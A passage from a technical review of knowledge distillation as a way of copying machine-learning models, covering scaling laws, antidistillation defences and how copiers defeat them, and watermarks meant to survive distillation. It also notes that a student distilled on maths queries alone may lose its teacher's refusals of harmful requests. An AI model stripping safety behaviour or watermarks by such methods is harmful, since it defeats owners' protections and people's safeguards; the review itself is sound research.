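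For language models, the form of the teacher's answers can matter more than their number. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model solved 3.4% of the test problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked reasoning from three commercial models. The student learns how to present an answer from both kinds of training, so the reasoning probably accounts for most of the difference.

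### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that students improved as their teachers improved, but only up to a point, after which better teachers produced worse students. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The team distilled language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss, the cross-entropy of its predictions on ordinary text. The divergence between student and teacher grew with every improvement in the teacher, which suggests that better teachers are harder to imitate.

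Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · [A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β]^γ

- L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher. Lower is better.
- N_S is the number of weights in the student, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors.
- D_S is the number of tokens in the distillation text.
- L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens, without a teacher.
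- The other symbols are positive constants, which Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more weights or more text, so a student with unlimited weights and text would match its teacher. The two factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate. For a weak teacher, the middle factor is close to zero, so the student matches the teacher's poor performance almost exactly. For a strong teacher, the middle factor is close to 1, and L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher's loss falls.

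An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the capacity gap. If c₀ is 2, the middle factor is 1 and the last factor is 4, then L_S = L_T + 4/L_T².

| Teacher's loss | Penalty for imperfect imitation | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.44 | 3.44 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.28 |

Lowering the teacher's loss from 3.0 to 2.0 helps the student, but lowering it further to 1.5 hurts the student because the penalty grows by more than the teacher's loss falls.

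The real formula predicted losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. It cannot be exactly right, because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, and some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

In the formula, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small, thoroughly trained teacher and a large, briefly trained one with the same loss should produce equally good students. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size alone determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues treat such a rule as a special case, which holds when every teacher has the best balance of size and training text for its computing budget. The student's training also matters. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language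 Models* (2026) concludes from their work that a student with a larger training budget may do best with a different teacher.

A copier usually wants one particular teacher, so the practical remedy is a larger student or more training. The results of Allouah and colleagues suggest that small students face this limit. A Llama student distilled from an open teacher with seven billion weights solves 57% of the GSM8K problems, while the teacher solves 87%. The students of the three commercial models did slightly worse, at 52% to 55%, although those models are much more capable. The comparison is loose because commercial services may show only summaries of their models' reasoning, but all of these students scored far below their teachers.

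### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues also asked when a teacher is worth using at all. Distillation is the more efficient choice if two conditions hold:

1. The student's training tokens or computing stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size.
2. The teacher already exists, or its owner has other uses for it.

Above the threshold, ordinary training matches distillation, because a student trained on unlimited text is limited only by its size, while a distilled student also depends on having the right teacher. If the computing budget must also cover training the teacher, and only one student is needed, ordinary training always produces a better student.

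A copier meets the second condition automatically, because the owner has already trained the teacher. A copier with plenty of text and computing power fails the first condition but may still gain from copying. The formula concerns predicting ordinary web text, which is abundant, whereas copiers of commercial models mostly want skills such as reasoning or programming, for which good examples are scarce and a capable teacher can write more.

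### Matching outputs across different architectures

Some distillation methods train the student to match the teacher's internal features as well as its answers. This works best when the two networks have similar layers. For a typical photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. ViT-s, a small vision transformer, cuts the same photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and keeps 384 numbers for each.

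A copier can add a trainable layer that converts one feature format to the other, but the information in the features differs too. Early convolutional layers use only a small neighbourhood of each position, while attention can combine distant parts of the picture from the first layer on. Training the transformer to reproduce the ResNet's features at a given depth may therefore make it learn features that suit convolutions but interfere with how it would otherwise solve the task. The transformer conversions described earlier could match internal outputs because each new layer replaced an old one and most of the network stayed the same.

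Outputs do not have this problem, because two image classifiers with the same classes give probabilities in the same format, whatever their layers. Jandial and colleagues distilled ResNets into three quite different convolutional networks, using both soft and true labels. The CIFAR-10 teacher was a ResNet-18 with 95.1% accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 teacher was a ResNet-50 with 78.0%.

| Student | CIFAR-10: true labels only | CIFAR-10: distilled | Accuracy loss, in points | CIFAR-100: true labels only | CIFAR-100: distilled | Accuracy loss, in points |
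|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 86.3% | 87.8% | 7.3 | 58.4% | 61.8% | 16.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 5.8 | 68.9% | 72.2% | 5.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 91.0% | 91.2% | 3.9 | 71.4% | 73.9% | 4.1 |

Distillation improved every student on CIFAR-100, but only ShuffleNetV2 came within five points of its teachers. On CIFAR-10, someone copying the model who already had the true labels would have gained almost nothing from the teacher. Matching outputs transfers knowledge between architectures, but the student's own ability limits how much of it the student can use.

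Transformers can be weaker students still, as the ViT-s in Mei and colleagues' experiments was, probably because they need more data than CIFAR-10 offers.

Language models raise a further difficulty because different families divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities refer to different lists of tokens. The student can still learn from the teacher's text. In the work of Allouah and colleagues, a Llama student learned from the written reasoning of a Qwen teacher, even though the two models use different tokens.

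### The same accuracy, different answers

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong. Suppose both networks classify 90 out of 100 images correctly. If the student makes the same ten mistakes as the teacher, they agree on all 100 images. If it makes ten mistakes on other images, they agree on only 80. In general, for a teacher with accuracy a and a student with accuracy b,

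a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Lukas and colleagues' ImageNet teacher is 75.5% accurate, so an equally accurate student could disagree with it on almost half of all images if their errors never overlapped. Real networks disagree less than this because the same images tend to be hard for all of them.

Full probabilities can differ even more than top answers. Jandial and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 with a second one trained to be just as accurate but to give different probabilities. The accuracies were 78.0% and 77.4%, yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks was 10.5, where 0 would mean identical outputs. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students beat their teachers, which they could do only by giving different outputs.

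Whether low fidelity matters depends on the copier's purpose. Someone who sells an image classifier needs correct answers and has no reason to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, but someone who wants customers to switch from the original without noticing has to reproduce them. The usual test of watermark removal checks only accuracy, so a student can pass it even if it copies the teacher rather unfaithfully. Low fidelity may even help the copier, because a student that differs from its teacher can lose the watermark more easily.

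### What average accuracy hides

Lukas and colleagues point out that a network can forget one ImageNet class entirely and lose only about 0.1% of its average accuracy. They noticed this when some watermarking schemes made the teacher unlearn a class during embedding, but the same applies to students. If the teacher scores 75.5% on each of the 1,000 classes, a student could fail completely on 66 of them, match the teacher on the rest, and still stay within the five-point limit. Lukas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for individual classes. Classes that are rare in the copier's data are the most likely to lose accuracy, although soft labels can help, as they did for Hinton and colleagues' student, which was trained without any examples of the digit 3.

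Accuracy on ordinary test images is also a poor measure of robustness, meaning how well a network handles altered or unusual inputs. The distillation loss covers only the inputs the copier uses, so the student may not learn the teacher's behaviour on other inputs, just as it may not learn a trigger response. Le Merrer and colleagues' watermark provides limited evidence about robustness because it consists of correct answers to slightly altered images. Students distilled on CIFAR-10 images lost it, but students distilled on ImageNet from random starting weights kept it. The difference was clearer in the converted language model described earlier, which nearly matched its teacher on the usual tests but could find hardly any facts in long texts.

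Safety behaviour should also depend on the queries. A model's refusals appear mainly in its answers to harmful requests, so a copier who asks only maths questions collects hardly any. The student might then acquire the teacher's skill without learning to refuse such requests. Accuracy on maths problems, the main measure in most of this section's language-model studies, would not reveal the difference. Unwanted behaviour can still carry over, and Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even if the distillation text is free of them.

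### Nasty teachers

Owners can also try to make their outputs poor teaching material. A design from 2021, the "nasty teacher", keeps a classifier's top answers correct but scrambles the other probabilities. The owner first trains an ordinary network t, then trains the nasty network n with the loss

L = H(y, n(x)) − ω · τ² · KL(n(x), t(x))

The first term rewards correct answers. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards probabilities that differ from those of the ordinary network. τ is the temperature, and ω is a small weight, at most 0.04 in Jandial and colleagues' experiments. The resulting network typically gives a few wrong classes almost as much probability as the right one, and a student that imitates these probabilities learns false similarities between classes.

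Jandial and colleagues developed two ways around the defence. The first raises the temperature to around 50, which flattens the false peaks and increases the smaller probabilities. It then mixes in the true label to restore the correct peak. The second trains a sequence of networks, each meant to be accurate but different from the one before, and averages their outputs with the teacher's. The false peaks differ from network to network, while real similarities between classes recur. On CIFAR-100, averaging roughly halved the distance between the nasty teacher's outputs and those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

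| Student on CIFAR-100 | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, high temperature | Nasty teacher, averaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 61.8% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.2% | 3.0% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 73.9% | 62.8% | 72.4% | 73.3% |

The collapse of MobileNetV2 is large, but a copier would notice it at once and could have reached 68.9% by training on true labels alone. The comparison also somewhat favors the recovery methods, because Jandial and colleagues tuned the temperature and weights for their own methods but used fixed settings for the students in the third column. A copier without labels could use a simpler method and train on the nasty teacher's top answers as hard labels, since they are nearly as accurate as the ordinary teacher's.

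Honest users of this ResNet-50 lose about half a point of accuracy, as well as meaningful probabilities that would help them tell when the network is unsure. Jandial and colleagues built a stronger defence from their second method, which cut ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.7% to 73.2%. The protected teacher scored 93.0%, two points below an ordinary one.

### Reasoning that is hard to learn from

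Owners of language models have more to alter, because a reasoning trace contains hundreds of words besides the final answer. Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling in 2025, in which the teacher avoids tokens that would help a stand-in student learn. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a game between the owner and the copier. Let v(x, y) be the value of output y to a student learning from prompt x. The owner's best reply is to multiply the probability of each output by exp(−λ·v), which makes valuable outputs rarer. The copier's best reply is to multiply each output's training weight by exp(η·v), which makes valuable outputs count for more. The constants λ and η set how strongly each side reacts.

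Allouah and colleagues tested both replies. Their adaptive student estimates the value of a trace by checking whether training on it would also reduce errors on separate practice problems, which requires no extra queries. They also proposed a defence that needs less computation, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a small model and so hides some of the information that only the teacher has. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

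| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that weights all traces equally | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that we can't say whether such a defence works without specifying what the copier can do. Antidistillation sampling lowers the student's score by 23 points if the copier is naive, but by only 5, about as much as the teacher loses, if the copier merely favours the better traces.

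Honest users of defended models get slower and less accurate answers, and often worse explanations. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch languages partway through answering an English question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) describes garbled syntax and endless repetition in the traces of defended models, even when the final answers were right. An AI judge rated the reasoning produced under Product-of-Experts as easier to check than that produced under antidistillation sampling, and the judge's scores agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30 traces.

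Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher unchanged and have a second model rewrite each trace before the user sees it. They searched automatically for the most damaging rewriting instructions. One model proposed instructions, and they scored each proposal by how much accuracy stand-in students lost after training on the rewritten traces. The best instructions cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder problems. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the damaged reasoning more thoroughly.

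The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, which seems to leave honest users better off. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriter, which had about 120 billion weights to the teacher's seven billion, corrected the teacher's mistakes. The owner of a leading model, however, has no stronger model to do this. Users also have to wait for the rewriting, which Allouah and colleagues found can make the reasoning considerably less readable.

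Ma and colleagues' defence held up when copiers paraphrased the traces or gave more weight to their key steps, and both attempts made the students worse. However, the paraphraser was a small model that rewords text without understanding the problem. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested a more capable one against their own defence. That defence shifts the teacher's internal activations so that it writes in an awkward style, with digressions, false starts or heavy jargon. It lowered most students' accuracy on GSM8K by 9% to 11%, and simple paraphrasing did not help the copier. But when a general-purpose model with 14 billion weights rewrote the traces in plain language, students could learn well from them again. A copier might be able to clean up Ma and colleagues' traces in the same way, although damaged logic should be harder to repair than awkward style.

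Ngo and Chattopadhyay alter answers only for customers whom a detector flags as likely copiers, which spares most honest users. The detector has to be very good, because when it missed half of a copier's queries, the student did about as well as with no defence. They did not measure the harm to honest customers flagged by mistake, who would get the digressions and false starts with no warning.

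## Can a watermark be built to survive distillation?

An ordinary trigger-set watermark disappears during distillation because a student can learn the whole task without learning the triggers. Designers try to prevent this by making the network use the same features for the watermark as for the task, or by putting the watermark into the answers the copier collects. Both methods interfere with the task, so the owner usually loses some accuracy.

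### Tying the mark to the task

After finding that distillation removed existing marks, Yang and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called ingrain. The owner first trains a separate network, the ingrainer, on nothing but the triggers and their prearranged labels. The owner then trains the main network F on ordinary inputs x with true labels y, using a loss that in outline is

C = L(F(x), y) + λ · L(F(x), G(x))

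Here G(x) is the ingrainer's output for the same input, and λ sets how closely the main network should follow it. The ingrainer was never trained on photographs of cats, so its output for one is arbitrary, but that output depends on the same weights that store the trigger answers. The second term shifts the main network's probabilities for ordinary inputs towards these arbitrary outputs. A student that learns to reproduce the shift is partly imitating the ingrainer, and may also learn some of its trigger answers. Accuracy falls because the shift moves the main network away from the correct labels.

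On one dataset, 30% of the mark survived distillation, and the marked network lost 2% of its accuracy. If the 30% uses the rescaled measure from the other experiments, it would mean about 370 matches out of 1,000 triggers in a ten-class task, where chance gives 100. The binomial test requires far fewer than 370. A copier who receives only top answers would see little of the tilt.

Entangled watermarks (EWE), the stamped-square scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, work on the network's internal features. To mix the features of stamped images with those of the class they are labelled as (the target class), the owner uses the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N feature vectors hᵢ, each from a group cᵢ (stamped images, or ordinary images of the target class), it is

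S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/τ) / Σ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/τ) ]

The upper sum runs over the other vectors j in the same group as i, and the lower sum over all other vectors k. Close neighbours count for more than distant ones, and τ controls how quickly influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of influence that comes from a vector's own group. It is close to 1 when the groups lie far apart, which makes S close to 0, and about one half when two equally large groups mix completely, which makes S about 0.69. The owner subtracts a multiple of S from the classification loss, so training increases the mixing. The network then recognises stamped images with the same features it uses for the target class, and a student that learns those features should also respond to the stamp.

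Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, measure this kind of overlap directly. In each layer, they average the network's features over the watermark inputs and over ordinary inputs, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two averages. They use the smallest cosine in any layer as their measure because, they argue, a single layer that keeps the mark and the task at right angles prevents the student from learning the mark. In their tests of stamps and other backdoors, the watermark success rate in copies dropped sharply once the overlap fell below 0.3, and the appearance of the trigger mattered much less. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because one variant of their own scheme had an overlap of only 0.04, and copies still gave the prearranged answer to 69% of its triggers.

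Published results for EWE differ greatly. Mei et al. and Xiao et al. both used EWE to watermark a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then distilled it into another ResNet-18.

| Test | Copier's inputs | Success rate in students |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, soft labels | 50,000 of the teacher's training images | 15.0% |
| Mei and colleagues, hard labels | 50,000 of the teacher's training images | 0.6% |
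| Mei and colleagues, synthetic images | 20 million images from a generator | 87.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, two copying methods | 25,000 images, from a small share of the training set and unrelated photographs | 99.3% and 99.7% |

The copier's inputs are the most likely explanation. EWE's mark is strong in students trained on synthetic or unrelated images but weak in students trained on the teacher's own training data. Lukas and colleagues found the same pattern for several simpler marks. The two teams also built their triggers separately, and unmarked networks gave the prearranged answer to 17.5% of Xiao and colleagues' triggers but to none of Mei and colleagues'. A 15% success rate would therefore be evidence of copying in Mei and colleagues' experiment but not in Xiao and colleagues'.

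### Rehearsing the theft

An owner can also copy the network during training, check whether the copy has the mark, and adjust. SSW, which Tan and colleagues published in 2023, adjusts the triggers. In each round, the owner changes the trigger images so that a simulated student is more likely to give the prearranged answers, trains the teacher on the new triggers, and distils the teacher into the simulated student again. This could produce triggers that work on any network, so the owner also makes sure that they fail on some unmarked networks.

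T2S, which Mei and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the triggers fixed and adjusts the teacher. The owner starts with a teacher that already has an ordinary watermark and a simulated student without one, then alternates between two updates. Let θ_T be the teacher's weights and θ_S the student's.

First, the simulated student takes one step of distillation on a batch of ordinary images:

θ_S′ = θ_S − λ · ∂L_KD/∂θ_S

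L_KD is the divergence between the two networks' probabilities and λ is the size of the step. The owner then shows the updated student a batch of triggers and computes its watermark loss, L_WM, which is high if the student gives the wrong answers. The new weights θ_S′ depend on what the teacher answered, so the chain rule shows how a change in the teacher would have changed this loss:

∂L_WM/∂θ_T = ∂L_WM/∂θ_S′ · ∂θ_S′/∂θ_T, where ∂θ_S′/∂θ_T = −λ · ∂²L_KD/∂θ_S∂θ_T

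The second derivative describes how the student's step would change if the teacher's weights changed slightly. In the second update, the teacher moves in the direction that would have taught the student more of the mark:

θ_T ← θ_T − μ · (∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α · ∂L_U/∂θ_T)

L_U is the ordinary classification loss, which protects the teacher's accuracy. The step size is μ, and α sets the balance. Mei and colleagues used α = 50 for CIFAR-10 and α = 15 for CIFAR-100.

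Suppose the teacher and student both compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the student minimises half the squared difference between their outputs. The trigger is (0, 1), and every ordinary input is (1, r), where r is the amount of the trigger's feature it contains. The student's output on the trigger is its weight w₂. One step of distillation on an ordinary input changes w₂ by λ · r · (teacher's output − student's output), where λ is the learning rate. The teacher can therefore influence the student's trigger response only by changing its own output on ordinary inputs, and the effect is proportional to r. If r is zero, no change to the teacher can affect that response. A deep network has more freedom because training can give it features that respond to both triggers and ordinary images.

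The default trigger in T2S is suited to surviving distillation because it consists of features that every student needs for the task. For CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues computed a pattern that captures the features an unmarked network uses to recognise trucks, added it to pictures of trucks, and labelled the results as frogs. An unmarked network should process these images as very typical trucks, so it is unlikely to classify them as frogs.

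They also tested two other kinds of trigger, with and without the rehearsal. The table gives the success rate in ResNet-18 students that learned from soft labels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no rehearsal | CIFAR-10, rehearsal | CIFAR-100, no rehearsal | CIFAR-100, rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 52.3% | 94.5% | 52.7% | 94.6% |
| Two ordinary images combined | 31.3% | 99.7% | 21.5% | 94.7% |
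| Pattern with features of one class | 3.7% | 99.9% | 28.9% | 97.4% |

The comparison is convincing because both conditions use the same triggers. Overlap with the task was not enough by itself, since the pattern made of truck features did worst on CIFAR-10 until the owner added the rehearsal. The marked CIFAR-10 teacher was only half a point less accurate than an unmarked one.

The simulated student has the teacher's architecture, but the mark also transferred to students with other architectures. With soft labels, success rates in those students ranged from 80% to 100%, although the students with attention layers were poor copies. With hard labels and the teacher's architecture, the success rate was 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.4% and 34.8% for the better version of SSW, which the compact-model preprint claims to remove. The hard-label students of T2S teachers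 were 7.5 and 10.5 points less accurate than their teachers, so a copier would have had little reason to want them.

Training students on true labels weakened the watermark more than training them on unfamiliar images did. CIFAR-10 students that learned from other image collections kept at least 99.8% of it. When Mei and colleagues distilled into MobileNet-v2 with both soft and true labels, the success rate fell to 73.9%, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and the students were slightly more accurate than their teachers. The scheme is therefore weakest against a copier who already has labelled data, though the success rate is still far above that of a network that wasn't copied.

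Unmarked networks gave the prearranged answer to 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 triggers and 0.1% of the CIFAR-100 triggers. With a gap this large, most thresholds would lead to the same verdict. But these networks had the teacher's architecture, so an owner who accuses the maker of a transformer should also measure the rate in unmarked transformers.

The rehearsal is quick for small networks. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the mark needs only one to three epochs. But the second derivatives take a lot of memory, and Mei and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models small enough to run on devices such as cameras and sensors.

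### Marking every ordinary answer

Even a copier who avoids triggers has to train on the teacher's ordinary answers. *Cosine Model Watermarking against Ensemble Distillation*, by Charette, Chu and colleagues, describes a watermark that adds a faint cosine wave to those answers. It is designed for copiers who query several companies' models and train a student on the average. Averaging dilutes a trigger response because the other models answer the trigger normally.

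The secret key consists of a class, a frequency f and a random direction v in the space of all possible images. Each image x has a position along this direction, p(x) = v·x. If the network gives the chosen class a probability q, the service returns

q̂ = (q + ε · (1 + cos(f · p(x)))) / (1 + 2ε)

and adjusts the other classes with the opposite wave so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, an original probability of 90% becomes a value between 81.8% and 90.9%, depending on the position of the image. The owner also uses the altered probabilities during training, so that the network can adapt to them.

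To test a suspect model, the owner queries it with many images, plots its probability for the chosen class against p(x), and looks for a peak at frequency f in the spectrum. Averaging over eight models, one of them marked, shrinks the wave to an eighth of its height but leaves its frequency unchanged. About 100 usable answers are enough to find the wave in a student of one teacher, and about 1,000 in a student of eight. Charette and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that a student with a lower distillation loss must carry a stronger wave.

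Karim and colleagues retested the scheme in 2026 with ResNet-18 teachers and students on CIFAR-100. The published detection rule found the wave in nine of ten teachers but in none of their students. The average signal was 12.2 times the noise in the teachers and 1.2 times in the students, and the detection threshold was 8. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real students have a distillation loss well above zero. A rapid wave along a random direction is probably hard for a network to learn, and a student can match the teacher quite well without it. The retest did not use ensembles, and Karim and colleagues were comparing the scheme with their own competing one.

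Their competitor, TwinMark, is easier for a student to pick up. It adds a fixed shift to the logits for each class, so the student has to learn only as many shifts as there are classes. The shifts encode a message b of 64 values, each +1 or −1:

z′ = z + α · G · C · (b ⊙ ψ_c)

Here z stands for the original logits, c is the predicted class, and ψ_c is a secret pattern of +1s and −1s for that class. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the message by this pattern position by position, which scrambles the message differently for each class. The secret matrices C and G compress the 64 values into 32 numbers and spread them over the 100 logits, and α keeps the shift small. To read the message, the owner averages the suspect's logits over test images of each class, reverses the spreading and the scrambling, and combines the results from all 100 classes. Combining them gives 3,200 measurements, whereas the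 32 from a single class are too few to determine 64 bits.

TwinMark also hides the message in the feature vectors that some services return for uses such as image search. Each bit there is the sign of a secret weighted sum of products of feature values, averaged over 256 fixed images.

Comparing the two marks shows how students inherit watermarks. Karim and colleagues put both marks in each of ten teachers and distilled each teacher twice. Students trained to match the feature vectors got 3.4% of the bits wrong in the feature mark and 49.5% in the logit mark, which is chance level. Students trained to match the probabilities got 11.1% wrong in the logit mark and 49.8% in the feature mark. All the students started from the same random weights as their teachers, but this did not help them inherit a mark in outputs they weren't imitating.

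An owner testing one of the marks needs 46 correct bits out of 64, which an unrelated network reaches by chance about three times in 10,000. Karim and colleagues applied the test to students with four other architectures, using five teachers for each.

| Student | Feature mark: wrong bits | Detected | Logit mark: wrong bits | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 5 of 5 | 5.6% | 5 of 5 |
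| VGG-16 | 3.4% | 5 of 5 | 0.6% | 5 of 5 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 4.1% | 5 of 5 | 22.8% | 5 of 5 |
| ViT-S/16, pre-trained | 4.1% | 5 of 5 | 27.8% | 4 of 5 |

The VGG-16 student, an older convolutional design, reproduced the logit mark better than students with the teacher's own architecture. The transformer students averaged about 46 correct bits, right at the threshold, which explains why one escaped detection. They also differed from the other students in starting weights and training settings, so their architecture may not be the reason for their scores.

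These students were within 0.7 points of the accuracy of similar students with unmarked teachers, so the mark did little harm to their accuracy. This comparison does not show how close they came to their own teachers. In the main experiment, where both networks were ResNet-18s, students were two to three points less accurate than their teachers. In another test, on 100 classes of larger photographs, the owner could detect all ten transformer students, but they were only 36.5% to 39.4% accurate, compared with about 60% for their teachers. Karim and colleagues call this a detection result only.

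Detecting TwinMark depends on which outputs the suspect model makes available. Reading the logit mark requires full probabilities or logits, and Karim and colleagues exclude services that return only the top answer. Reading the feature mark requires feature vectors in the expected coordinates. Rotating those vectors makes the mark unreadable, even though it preserves every distance between them. The scheme also reduces the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points and more than doubles its training time.

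Some secret keys can make the test repeatedly flag unmarked networks. With a fresh key, the test flagged none of ten unmarked teachers or their students, but ten networks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. Karim and colleagues then tried 100 keys on every network. Two keys produced all the false alarms, and one of them flagged 18 of 30 unmarked networks. The test's stated error rate is an average over all possible keys, so an owner who drew that key would repeatedly accuse innocent firms. Trying the key on several unmarked networks beforehand would reveal the problem.

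### Whole images and whole classes

*ComMark*, a scheme from December 2025, uses a trigger that covers the entire image but is almost invisible. The owner compresses some training images much as the JPEG format does and gives them all the same target label. The compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength F of every pattern to a multiple of a step Q:

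F′ = round(F/Q) · Q

At the quality setting in the paper, Q is about 3 for the coarsest pattern and about 20 for the finest. A coarse pattern's strength drops only from 100 to 99.2, while a fine pattern with a strength of 8 disappears. During training, an extra loss moves the features of compressed images towards those of the target class. The training images also include cropped, rotated and otherwise altered ones, so that other kinds of processing neither hide the mark nor trigger it.

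The paper reports results for students of several architectures, all distilled with soft labels from a CIFAR-10 teacher with 88.1% accuracy. An unmarked network assigned the target label to 9.5% of the compressed images.

| Student | Accuracy | Accuracy loss, in points | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (the teacher's architecture) | 77.6% | 10.6 | 98.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.6% | 12.5 | 92.9% |
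| AlexNet | 31.8% | 56.3 | 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 27.6% | 60.6 | 76.8% |

A second table in the paper gives the ResNet-18 student's accuracy as 88.1%, the same as the teacher's, which looks like a copying error. None of the students comes within five points of the teacher's accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about copies good enough to sell.

Some of these results may not show that the mark survived. A network that gives one label to most images will score highly on any test in which that label is the right answer. If the VGG16 student gave the target label to 77% of all images, compressed or not, it could reach an accuracy of about 33%, which is higher than its actual accuracy. The ResNet-34 result is sounder, because a student that gave the target label to 93% of all images could not exceed 17%. The problem is most obvious for traffic signs, where one student had a success rate of 100%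 and an accuracy of 4.7%. Researchers could settle the question by counting how often each student gives the target label to the same images without compression.

In another CIFAR-10 test with the teacher's architecture, switching from soft to hard labels lowered the success rate from 94.5% to 84.6% and accuracy from 62.7% to 45.7%. The trigger can also harm honest customers, because JPEG is a common format and anyone who compresses a small image in the same way before uploading it would get the owner's target label instead of a correct answer.

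Xiao and colleagues propose class-feature watermarks, in which the mark is a network's tendency to treat a mixed collection of photographs as one class. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 photographs from ten classes that the task doesn't include and gives them all the same label, without stamping or hiding a pattern in them. A network that wasn't copied from the owner's should spread the photographs over many labels.

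Further training then adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One increases the overlap between the collection's average features and those of ordinary images, so that students inherit the mark. The other keeps the collection's features close together along the directions in which distillation tends to shift them. On CIFAR-10, the two terms raised the success rate in copies from 57% to 91% and reduced the teacher's accuracy by less than half a point. When Xiao and colleagues replaced these terms with the soft nearest neighbour loss, the success rate was 73% and accuracy fell by more than three points.

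Some copies still group the collection together but assign much of it a second label, so Xiao and colleagues add the shares of the two labels. They argue that the owner can predict the second label from the teacher's features. An owner who instead chose it after seeing the suspect's answers would raise the score of innocent networks too. Across five tasks with images, text and speech, unmarked networks scored 7% to 15% on this two-label measure, and copies scored 81% to 97%.

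Xiao and colleagues also distilled between ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG19 in every combination on CIFAR-10, and report that the architecture made little difference. All three are convolutional, so the experiment doesn't show how well the mark would survive in a transformer. In the main experiment, where the copies had the teacher's architecture, the CIFAR-10 copies lost 4.0 points of accuracy with one copying method and 7.4 with the other.

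### When the copier keeps going

Even if a watermark survives distillation, the copier controls the new network and can alter it further. A removal test that Xiao and colleagues designed for this situation reduced the success rates of earlier schemes by at least 88.79%, with little loss of accuracy. They report that their own scheme scored at least 70.15% in copies after the same test, but one of their ten results is 64.67%.

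Those two headline figures use different measures, since the second counts two labels. The paper also gives numbers for a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 copies. The triggers in MEA-Defender, one of the schemes in the table, combine ordinary images from two classes.

| Scheme | One label: before the test | After | Two labels: before the test | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 99.7% | 5.9% | 99.7% | 22.3% |
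| MEA-Defender | 99.2% | 4.8% | 99.5% | 15.5% |
| Class-feature watermark | 91.2% | 65.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |

The class-feature mark is much more durable on either measure. However, the same team designed both the test and the scheme. The test targets marks that alter and relabel individual images, which class-feature watermarks don't do. A removal method aimed at class-feature watermarks would be a harder test.

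This test predates T2S and has not been run on it. The T2S mark survived a second distillation almost intact, at 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and also survived moderate pruning and rounding of the student's weights. But its default trigger alters images and relabels them, so Xiao and colleagues' result is a reason for caution. Karim and colleagues ran five removal methods on TwinMark students. Four erased the logit mark in all ten students that had it, but none of the five erased the feature mark. Every method also reduced accuracy by 11 to 19 points, and by about as much in students with no mark. The accuracy loss therefore came from the methods, and a gentler one might remove the logit mark with less of it.

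### Recognising a copy without a mark

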